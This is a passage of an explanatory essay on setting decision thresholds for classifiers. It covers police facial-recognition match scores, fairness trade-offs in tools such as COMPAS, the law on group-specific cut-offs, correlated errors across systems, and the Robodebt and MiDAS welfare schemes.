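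Essex Police has used a threshold of 55 on Corsight AI's scale since August 2024, and it published several paragraphs explaining its choice. According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the force later paused its live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* describes the National Physical Laboratory's own test of Corsight's software, which used watchlists of up to 180,000 people and assessed fairness between groups at three thresholds. Assessing fairness at specific thresholds is more informative than giving a verdict on the software as a whole.

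The College of Policing's guideline of about one false alert per 1,000 faces limits the error rate instead of the match score, so it can apply to systems that score on different scales. A force that changes supplier or doubles its watchlist has to find a new threshold to meet the same limit. The guideline is lax, but a tighter limit of the same kind would be easier to compare across forces than score thresholds such as 0.64 and 55.

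In the United States, the FBI has relied more on the length of the candidate list. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that the bureau's face search returned between two and 50 candidates, with 20 as the default. A vendor's default can also determine the threshold. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, left the threshold at the default of 80%, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should use a threshold of 99%, so a police department that kept the default would have been using a much lower threshold than Amazon recommended.

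### New software and a promised law

The Home Office has bought software from Idemia to replace the national database's current software. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software missed no matches and returned no false ones at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981. On the test pictures, a force wouldn't have to accept more missed suspects to get fewer false matches, which is an improvement on the Cognitec software.

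The choice of threshold still matters outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false identification rate was 5% overall and 8.2% for people in their twenties. At 7,727, the software recognised 97.4% of Asian people but only 92.5% of Black people. The Home Office says the new software has no statistically significant bias, but this is true only at some thresholds. The error-free range also comes from the same good photographs and 180,000 references. Searching millions more faces would probably raise its lower end, and blurred pictures would lower the scores of true matches, so the range could shrink or vanish.

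The Home Office said in December 2025 that it expected the new software to be in use in 2026. The inspectorate recommends in its report that the new national system be in place by December 2027, with mandatory training. Police were still using the old software when the report came out.

No statute sets a match threshold for British police, and the inspectorate found no comprehensive legal framework for facial recognition. It wants the Home Office to consider legislation and to require a statutory code of practice for retrospective searches. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) announced on 4 November 2026 that the government intends to legislate. The law would give police and other public bodies specific powers and obligations, and create an independent oversight body that could monitor compliance and enforce standards. Big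 Brother Watch expects the measures to be part of the Police Reform Bill.

Writing a score into the law would be a mistake, since 0.64 means nothing on Idemia's scale and a safe threshold for one database may be unsafe for a larger one. Parliament could instead limit the false identification rate, measured on police-quality pictures and a database of realistic size, and require whoever changes the threshold to publish the new setting and the reasons for it. Under such a rule, the council could still have lowered the threshold in November 2024, but it would have had to tell the public.

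## May different groups face different thresholds?

Some of the unequal errors in police face searches came from software that recognised some groups less well than others, and better software can reduce them. But a single threshold can give two groups very different error rates even when a given score means the same thing for both. One proposed remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, which can equalise the error rates but has drawbacks and is often illegal.

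### One threshold, two false positive rates

Suppose the benefits office scores 1,000 claims from each of two groups, A and B. The classifier gives every claim either 0.2 or 0.6, and it is calibrated in both groups, so 60% of the claims that score 0.6 in each group misstate income. In group A, 500 claims score 0.6, compared with 200 in group B. The office holds payment on every claim that scores 0.5 or more.

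| Group | Misstated, flagged | Correct, flagged | Misstated, not flagged | Correct, not flagged | Base rate | False positive rate | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 200 | 100 | 400 | 40% | 33% | 75% | 60% |
| B | 120 | 80 | 160 | 640 | 28% | 11% | 43% | 60% |

Someone in group A who files a correct claim is three times as likely as someone in group B to have her payment held. Nobody at the office treated the groups differently. More of A's claims score 0.6, and 40% of the claims with that score are correct, so the office holds payment on more of A's correct claims.

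The best-known real case is COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring American criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as White ones. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for either group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims were true and that the second led to the first, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the White ones.

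### The impossibility results

Chouldechova's argument rests on an identity that holds for any classifier at any threshold. With π as the base rate,

false positive rate = π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision × sensitivity

If two groups have the same precision and sensitivity but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier makes no wrong flags. If the office could raise B's sensitivity to A's 75% while keeping precision at 60%, B's false positive rate would be 19%, still well below A's 33%.

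Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores, before anyone picks a threshold. They set three requirements: scores should be calibrated within each group, people with the predicted outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people without it. All three can hold only if the classifier predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

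The reason takes only a little algebra. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If people with the condition average *a* and people without it average *b*, then π*a* + (1 − π)*b* = π, which rearranges to

π / (1 − π) = *b* / (1 − *a*)

Two groups with the same *a* and *b* must therefore have the same π, unless *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which is perfect prediction. In the benefits example, correct claims average 0.33 in group A and 0.24 in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all three conditions can nearly hold only if the groups have nearly the same π or prediction is nearly perfect. Their result applies equally to a caseworker who estimates risks in her head.

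The same threshold can still flag different shares of two groups with equal base rates. If a third group's 1,000 claims all scored 0.4, its base rate would be the same as A's, but the office would flag none of them.

### Thresholds that equalise the errors

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed adjusting the decision rule after the classifier is built. Their stricter standard, equalised odds, requires every group to have the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate. Their looser one, equal opportunity, requires only that people who merit the favourable decision, such as borrowers who would repay, get it at the same rate in every group.

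Each group has its own ROC curve, and equalised odds requires an operating point that both groups can reach. If straight lines join the points on each curve, the curves for A and B cross at a false positive rate of 22% and a sensitivity of 50%. To reach that point, the office would hold a random two-thirds of A's claims that score 0.6. It would hold all of B's claims that score 0.6, plus one in eight of B's claims that score 0.2.

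Across both groups, the office would find 340 misstated claims instead of 420 and wrongly flag 293 correct ones instead of 280. Group A would have 67 fewer wrong flags and group B 80 more. Real scores take many values, so random selection is usually less necessary, and equal opportunity normally doesn't require it.

Hardt and colleagues tested their standards on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender that profits from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. With one cut-off for everyone, among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian people. Equal opportunity removed that gap and kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, compared with 99.3% for the single cut-off. Equalised odds kept 80.2%, and approving the same share of every group kept 69.8%.

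They also make an argument about incentives that I find more persuasive than the profit figures would suggest on their own.

When a lender predicts repayment poorly for a small group, some good borrowers in that group are refused loans and can do nothing about it. Equal opportunity shifts the cost of poor predictions to the lender, which can collect better data to improve them.

Group-specific thresholds also face serious objections. Two people with the same risk can get different decisions because of their group. Under equalised odds, the lender must also judge everybody as poorly as it judges the group it understands least. A lower threshold for one group means more loans to people in that group who will default, leaving them with fees and a damaged credit record.

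Hardt and colleagues also show that no test using only scores, outcomes and group membership can distinguish between two imaginary worlds with identical statistics. In one, the most accurate score relies on race or a stand-in for it, and in the other it relies only on something like wealth. They therefore treat unequal error rates as a reason to investigate, and they recommend better features and more data before adjusting any thresholds.

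### The case for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that if each type of error does the same harm whoever it affects, applying one threshold on true risk to everyone gives the greatest overall benefit. The best rule that also equalises detention rates or false positive rates across groups generally needs a different threshold for each group. Using their own risk model, they measured how much overall benefit is lost by equalising these rates among 3,377 Broward County defendants, comparing rules that would each detain 30% of them before trial.

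| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates at similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold also had a drawback, because it would detain Black defendants at more than twice the rate of White defendants (40% compared with 18%). Among those who committed no violent crime in the next two years, the rates would be 32% and 14%.

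Corbett-Davies and colleagues still see a strong argument for a single threshold, because it holds everyone to the same standard. With separate thresholds, a judge could release a Black defendant and detain a White one who is equally dangerous. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that victims of violent crime usually know their attacker, so a laxer threshold for one community may leave its own members less safe.

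The proof assumes that errors are equally harmful for everyone. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* concedes that detaining a Black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a White one, which could justify different thresholds. The argument also depends on a reliable measure of risk, and arrests are an imperfect record of crime.

A calibrated risk measure can still be untrustworthy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every White defendant, and who detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. He uses what he knows about Black defendants to score them at 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores what he knows about White defendants and gives them all their group's average of 20%. His scores are calibrated and he applies the same threshold to everyone, yet the only people he detains are the Black defendants he scored at 40%.

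A single cut-off score can also apply different risk thresholds to different groups. Women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who detained everyone scoring 7 or more would therefore hold women to a harsher standard than men. Including sex when calculating the score, or setting a higher cut-off for women, would correct this. A blanket rule against different cut-offs could prevent the organisation from treating people with the same risk the same way.

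### What does a gap in error rates show?

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that error rates can be evidence of unfairness. In her view, equal precision is about what an official should believe of a person, whereas fairness is about how to treat people. She argues that if the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, this is a reason to suspect unfairness, though not proof, because the organisation may be weighing mistakes about one group differently from mistakes about another.

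In the benefits example, the office wrongly flags two claims in group A for each misstated claim it misses, while in group B the ratio is reversed. This difference looks suspicious by Hellman's test, even though the office uses the same threshold for both groups and so accepts the same number of wrong flags per misstated claim at the margin. The ratios differ because they average over all the claims, and the groups have different mixes of scores.

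A group's success rate depends on both the threshold it faces and its spread of risk. If minority borrowers repay more often than White ones, the lender may have demanded more of them, or the groups may have different spreads of risk. Economists call this ambiguity the problem of infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) presents a test that estimates the thresholds and the spreads together. The researchers applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that comparing outcomes alone could mislead.

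Hellman's ratio is most useful when outsiders can't see the threshold, or doubt that the scores are equally informative for both groups. Where the threshold is public and the scores are sound, it is weak evidence of the office's intentions. It still reflects a real burden, since people in group A with correct claims have more payments held through no fault of their own.

### The frontier between fairness and performance

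In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) considered every possible decision rule and a wide range of fairness measures based on how much each group benefits on average. They proved that the rules with the best trade-off between fairness and performance always apply a threshold to each group's probabilities, and that these thresholds may differ between groups. A developer who instead alters the training data or the learning method can do no better.

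An optimal rule can be hard to defend when the decision can hurt the people it is meant to help, as a drug can harm healthy patients. The rule may equalise the groups' averages by favouring the people in one group who are least likely to benefit.

Wilms and Heitz also tested an existing learning method on American census data. Although the method had no access to the protected attribute, it moved towards a lower cut-off for one group and a higher one for the other as they required more equal results. It could do this because other features carried much of the same information. This was one method on one dataset, but it shows that deleting a column for sex or race doesn't guarantee a common threshold. Their theorem covers one fairness measure at a time, so it doesn't settle whether the same holds for equalised odds.

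Gupta and colleagues compared shared and group-specific rules on five datasets. They scored each type of rule from 0 to 1 on how good a range of trade-offs it offers. On the German loan data, when fairness meant equal average benefit, a shared threshold scored 0.29, separate thresholds scored 0.63, and separate rules that decided borderline cases partly by chance scored 0.96. When fairness meant protecting the worst-off group, a shared threshold already scored 0.80, so separate thresholds could improve on it much less.

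### American law

Since 1991, section 703(l) of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-off scores, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress aimed the ban at race-norming, in which employment offices ranked applicants only against others of their own race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a later computer science proposal that similarly converts risk scores into percentiles within each group.

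Courts have said that some physical tests may use different thresholds for men and women. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court considered an FBI fitness test that required 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women. It held that such standards can be lawful if they reflect physiological differences and are equally demanding for both sexes.

An employer also can't easily discard a threshold's results after seeing them. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself racial discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a lawsuit over the exam. The Court did allow employers to consider fairness to all groups while designing a test.

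Public bodies must also comply with the Constitution. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expected race-specific thresholds to trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard of review. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina made such thresholds even harder to defend. The ruling concerned universities, but its reasoning leaves little room for a court or welfare office to set a separate cut-off for each race.

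In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by race, sex and several other characteristics, which rules out the group thresholds that Hardt and colleagues modelled. A statistically sound scoring system may still use age, as long as it doesn't count age against older applicants. Outside mortgages, lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race, so they have to estimate it to compare error rates across racial groups.

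A separate body of law deals with disparate impact, where a neutral rule falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification. Here federal enforcement has changed sharply:

- In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority.
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told staff to close most charges based only on disparate impact by the end of that September.
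- In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to drop it from its credit rules, and the housing department made a similar proposal in January 2026.

Agencies can't repeal Title VII's disparate-impact provisions, so workers can still sue over a cut-off that disproportionately excludes one group and isn't justified by the job. Lenders' position is less certain because their statute doesn't explicitly mention disparate impact, so they need to check the regulations in force.

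Much of the rest is scholarly argument. Hellman contends that using race inside a model, for example to decide which other facts are informative about a person, is not necessarily unlawful unequal treatment. Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that the law allows some race-conscious steps to remove bias while a model is being built. Neither argument makes it legally safe for an employer to use different cut-offs by race when making decisions.

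### European and British law

EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, which uses a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim, so a single threshold with unequal results needs such a justification. The law allows direct discrimination by race or sex only in narrow exceptions, so setting a separate threshold for each race is usually unlawful.

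Statistical accuracy is not always a legal defence for treating groups differently. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums on actuarial grounds. Insurers had to stop setting individual prices by sex from 21 December 2012. The ruling poses a problem for anyone who wants to correct a score like COMPAS by adding sex.

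Positive action, meaning measures to help a disadvantaged group, is a tightly limited exception. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court rejected a Swedish rule similar to a lower cut-off for the under-represented sex, which preferred an adequately qualified candidate of that sex over a better-qualified candidate of the other.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 sets similar limits. An employer may prefer someone from an under-represented group only when the candidates are equally qualified, and may not do so as a routine policy. Cheshire Police tried to comply by treating all 127 candidates who had passed an interview as equal, and then applying positive action. In 2019 an employment tribunal found that the force had unlawfully rejected a White heterosexual man, because passing the interview did not make the candidates equally qualified.

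British public bodies must also consider how their systems affect different groups. South Wales Police lost a 2020 case over live facial recognition partly because it had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias.

European scholars disagree about how discrimination law applies to classifiers that reconstruct a protected characteristic from other data. The method that Wilms and Heitz tested appears to have done this. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lloyd argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that some cases usually treated as indirect discrimination are direct. If courts agreed, organisations could no longer justify those cases with a legitimate aim.

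### Three alternatives

Better features are the most attractive alternative, because they can reduce errors for everyone. Suppose a new payroll record let the benefits office score every claim either 0.1 or 0.9, with the scores still calibrated. At the same threshold of 0.5, the false positive rates would fall to about 6% in group A and 3% in group B. A's rate would still be twice B's, but the office would wrongly flag 60 people instead of 280. But better features may require more intrusive data, and they may be less informative about some groups than others.

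An organisation can also set one stricter threshold for everyone. This reduces the number of people wrongly flagged in every group, but it doesn't make the rates equal. Some critics of ProPublica thought its COMPAS cut-off of 4 was too low and suggested 7, but Chouldechova found a large gap in those rates at 7 too. She cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Those ratios imply flagging people once their risk of reoffending passes a threshold somewhere between about 6% and 28%, whereas around 60% of defendants who scored 7 were arrested again. The stricter cut-off is hard to defend on those estimates, though someone who thinks they understate the harm of jailing an innocent person may still prefer it.

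The third alternative is to vary the threshold with the context. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of a defendant who is the only carer for her children, so detaining her does more harm than detaining most defendants. The benefits office could similarly set a higher threshold for claimants without savings. If a missed claim costs €400, and a wrongly held payment costs €400 for someone with savings and €1,200 for someone without, the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75 respectively.

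Suppose half of group A's claimants who score 0.6 have no savings, compared with a quarter of group B's. The office would now pay those without savings, and the false positive rate would fall from 33% to 17% for group A and from 11% to 8% for group B. The office would also miss 180 more misstated claims. Two claimants with the same score and the same savings would get the same decision whatever their group.

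Context can serve as a proxy for group membership. In July 2025 the US Justice Department warned recipients of federal funds against using neutral criteria chosen as proxies for race. That guidance isn't binding, and in 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's race-neutral admissions policy, which opponents said was designed to change the school's racial mix. An office will find it easier to defend a higher threshold if its records link the threshold to missed rent payments than if they cover only the racial balance of the results.

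## Why do errors fall repeatedly on the same people?

Comparing error rates between groups doesn't show how the errors are spread within each group. Two offices could each wrongly flag 5% of correct claims in every group every month, but one might flag different claimants each month while the other flags the same ones.

Human judgment tends to follow the first pattern. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish bias, an error that judgments share, from noise, the scatter among judgments that should be identical. Executives at one insurance company expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue that these errors add up rather than cancel out, since an overpriced policy and an underpriced one are both mistakes. But a customer who gets a bad quote can at least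 ask someone else, and will probably get a different price.

A fixed rule gives the same answer each time, so the claimant who scored 0.27 will score 0.27 again next month if her facts haven't changed. At a threshold of 0.2, the office will then hold her payment again. This will happen even if an investigator cleared her the first time, unless someone feeds that result back into the system.

### Ten checks at a 5% false positive rate

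Suppose 1,000 people who have done nothing wrong each go through ten checks, and each check has a false positive rate of 5%. Each check wrongly flags 50 people, for a total of 500 wrong flags. If the errors are independent, a person has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of getting through all ten checks without a flag. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the same 50 people get all 500 flags. In an intermediate case, a fifth of the people have a 20% chance of a wrong flag at each check and the rest have a 1.25% chance.

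| Errors | Never wrongly flagged | Once | Twice or more | Total wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 599 | 315 | 86 | 500 |
| Mixed | 727 | 143 | 130 | 500 |
| Perfectly correlated | 950 | 0 | 50 (all ten times) | 500 |

An auditor who examines one check at a time will find a rate of 5% in all three rows. To tell them apart, she has to link each person's records across checks.

Which row is worst depends on what the checks are for. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, describe three companies that each wrongly reject two of the same ten excellent candidates. If all three reject the same two, those two get no offers. If the rejected pairs don't overlap, every candidate still gets at least two. A first offer matters far more to a candidate than a second, so scattered errors do less harm.

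Fraud investigations are different, because every flag burdens the person flagged. Independent errors would put 401 innocent people through at least one investigation, compared with 50 under perfect correlation. Someone who thinks the first accusation causes most of the harm might prefer correlated errors, though that would be hard to justify to the 50 people investigated repeatedly.

### Many organisations, one model

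Checks by separate organisations become correlated when the organisations buy the same product or train their models on the same data. Computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that all plant the same crop.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when that algorithm is the most accurate one available. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm used its own ranking instead, it would get an independent assessment of the remaining candidates, which is often worth more than a small gain in accuracy.

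In a small example, the effect is real but tiny. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan also use, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does. Yet when both use it, their two hires are together worth 2.47 on average, compared with 2.48 if both had kept their own rankings.

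Later theory also suggests the loss is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a bound on it for one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that firms could share an ensemble, which combines many algorithms into one ranking. In its simulations, a shared ensemble did best, separate algorithms did almost as well, and a single shared algorithm did noticeably worse.

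These results concern the average quality of the people hired. If every firm wrongly rejects a candidate, that average barely changes as long as someone almost as good takes the job. A shared ensemble should make fewer mistakes than a single algorithm, but every firm that relies on it will make the same ones.

### How much do real systems' errors overlap?

Toups and colleagues tested commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon on eleven datasets. For each task, they took three competing systems and counted how often all three were wrong about the same case. The table compares three of their results with the rate expected if errors were independent, which is the product of the three systems' error rates.

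| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken digits (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Naming the emotion on a face (FER+) | 16%, 32%, 32% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Judging whether a review is positive (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Improving individual systems did little for the cases that every system got wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system began to judge correctly 78 reviews in the WAIMAI set that all three systems had misjudged, but it also began to misjudge 78 others that both rivals got wrong. Across all the improvements in the study, both other systems had failed on only about 10% of the newly corrected cases, compared with 27% of the cases that could have been corrected.

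Some of the overlap arises because certain cases are hard for any system. But difficulty alone could explain it only if about a quarter of the cases were some 3.5 times as error-prone as the average, which Toups and colleagues consider extreme. They suspect that shared data and components also contribute, but couldn't test this because the companies disclose so little about their products. Experiments with models whose training is known give some support to that suspicion. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found that sharing training data made outcomes more alike, usually more so for individuals than for groups. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results.

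Different people also sometimes make errors on the same cases. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists were both right or both wrong even more often, relative to chance, than two diagnostic models were. Two doctors are a very small sample, but they had presumably learned from similar textbooks and cases, and shared training makes a second opinion less useful.

A second language model can repeat the first one's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice benchmark, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random from three wrong answers. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. An employer who replaces one leading model with another, or uses one to check the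 other's rejections, may therefore get less independence than they would expect from two different brands.

### Robodebt

Government agencies can produce the same pattern without a trained classifier. Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare overpayments. It averaged a person's yearly income from tax records over the fortnights of the year and compared the average with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher and the person didn't disprove it, the government demanded money back.

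Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in half a year of work, then correctly reported no income during half a year on benefits. Averaging gives her A$500 in every fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$6,500. Someone with a steady wage all year would never have this problem. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the royal commission into the scheme, explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that the method was unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. It was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The scheme also went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so a person with irregular work could appear to owe money for several years.

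Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A Senate inquiry's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued some 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The royal commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Some of the 433,000 may have misreported their income, but averaging couldn't distinguish them from people who had reported it correctly.

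### MiDAS

Michigan had already made a similar mistake with MiDAS, which opened to claimants in October 2013. According to the claimants' complaint, as described by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, MiDAS spread the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly over its weeks. Anyone who worked for five weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits for the other eight would appear to have worked the whole quarter. People who claim unemployment benefits have often just lost a job, so this error was likely to affect the people the programme served.

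In the second step, MiDAS used a multiple-choice questionnaire to decide whether a discrepancy was fraud. It sometimes sent the questionnaire to an online account that the claimant no longer used. If the claimant picked certain answers or did not reply within ten days, the system treated the discrepancy as deliberate fraud, even if the claimant had never seen the questionnaire.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed, and reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70% (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in which an investigator had also been involved. The often-quoted 93% reversal rate, from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), covers only the first batch of about 22,000 computer-made findings.

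A reversal doesn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency said that in most reversed cases people had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended fraud. It had an interest in saying so. Even for someone who had been overpaid, a wrong finding of fraud was serious, because the penalty was four times the overpayment.

The 44% matters for anyone who hopes a human reviewer will catch a rule's mistakes. Partway through the review, the agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement. Staff had largely accepted the same faulty figures rather than making independent errors, so their involvement helped much less than it would have if they had asked employers for weekly wages.

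Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the court's opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The agency's director had automatic fraud findings switched off around August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

### When does an arbitrary rejection become a wrong?

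Robodebt and MiDAS used bad rules, but a fairly good rule can also fail the same person everywhere it is used. Deborah Hellman and the philosopher Kathleen Creel call this systemic exclusion. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) lists this and other names for the problem. Hellman and Creel begin by conceding that a single arbitrary rejection usually doesn't wrong anyone.

Suppose a lender's model has learned from a few unlucky cases to reject graduates of one small college. These rejections are arbitrary because they don't help the lender make money. But a lender has no general duty to applicants to pursue profit competently, so on Creel and Hellman's view a rejected graduate has no moral complaint about the arbitrariness itself. She would have a moral complaint if the lender had broken a promise or rejected her because of her race.

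If every lender uses that model, she can't borrow at all. Being shut out of a whole area of life is a serious harm, and whoever causes it needs to justify it. An arbitrary rule doesn't justify it, and even a rule that increases profits may not, since a small gain for lenders is a poor reason to exclude someone from credit altogether. Creel and Hellman therefore want to make decisions less uniform, which they think is easier than finding and removing every arbitrary feature.

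The first half of this argument fits private firms better than public bodies. Courts in many countries require government agencies to have rational grounds for what they do to people, so even one arbitrary decision by a benefits office can be unlawful. The second half applies more strongly to such an office. One office with one rule is already a monoculture, because a claimant can't take her claim to a competitor.

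### Randomising borderline cases

Creel and Hellman's remedy relies on model multiplicity, where several models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. The disagreements matter most near the threshold, where a small difference in score changes the decision. Suppose the benefits office could have bought any of five equally accurate models, which give one claimant scores of 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.12. With a threshold of 0.2, two of the five would flag her, so her payments depend on which model the office bought.

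The office could instead pick one of the five models at random for each claim. It would then flag her about four times in ten, and the chance of flagging ten of her claims in a row would be about one in 10,000. A simpler version keeps one model and chooses at random which claims to flag among those that score close to the threshold. This costs little if the scores are calibrated. If a wrong flag costs €100 and a missed claim €400, holding a claim with an 18% chance of being misstated costs only €10 more on average than paying it. But paying a claim with a 50% chance costs €150 more on average than holding it, so the office should limit the random choice to a narrow band around the threshold.

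A reasonable objection to a lottery is that it treats identical cases differently. A single model treats them the same, but near the threshold, the result they receive depends partly on which model the office happened to choose. A claimant may still find it easier to accept a decision that comes with a reason than one that depended on a draw. Drawing among whole models helps a little, since the office can at least explain why the selected model flagged her. The office would also have to record each draw so that others could later check whether staff had rerun the lottery until they got the result they wanted.

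Averaging the five scores is an obvious alternative to drawing lots, and is usually more accurate. This claimant's average is 0.19, so the office would always pay her. But it would always hold the payment of someone whose average was 0.21, and if other agencies used the same average, they would all flag that person too. The choice is therefore partly between making fewer errors and spreading them across more people. For loans and jobs, where one acceptance can be enough, there is a good case for giving up a little accuracy. The case is weaker for fraud investigations, because a lottery would lead to investigations of people whom a fixed rule would have left alone.

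Randomisation also can't help with errors that all the models share. If the Australian government had built five models and fed them all averaged income, all five would have flagged the student with A$13,000 as a cheat.

### Correcting a systematic error

Consistency makes these errors more damaging, but also easier to find and correct. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was unsound, it could identify everyone the method had affected. In 2020 it decided to reduce every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to the library entry for the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. If thousands of officials had each misjudged people's incomes differently, someone would have had to reopen the files one by one, and many victims would never have known anything was wrong.

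An organisation has to correct the rule as well as the individual cases. Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. Each decision dealt with one person's debt, and the government kept using the method until November 2019.

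A benefits office could catch such a mistake sooner by keeping a list of claimants it has flagged and cleared more than once. If errors were independent, the list would be short and its members would have little in common. A long list full of students and seasonal workers would be a reason to check how the office calculates income before considering a change to the threshold.

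## What happens to a fixed threshold when the population changes?

Last year's threshold may not suit this year's claims, even if the office calculates income correctly. If the only change is that misstated claims have become rarer, a short formula can correct the scores. If employers have changed how they report wages, so that a mismatch no longer suggests a misstated income, the office needs new data and probably a new model.

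### Correcting for a new base rate

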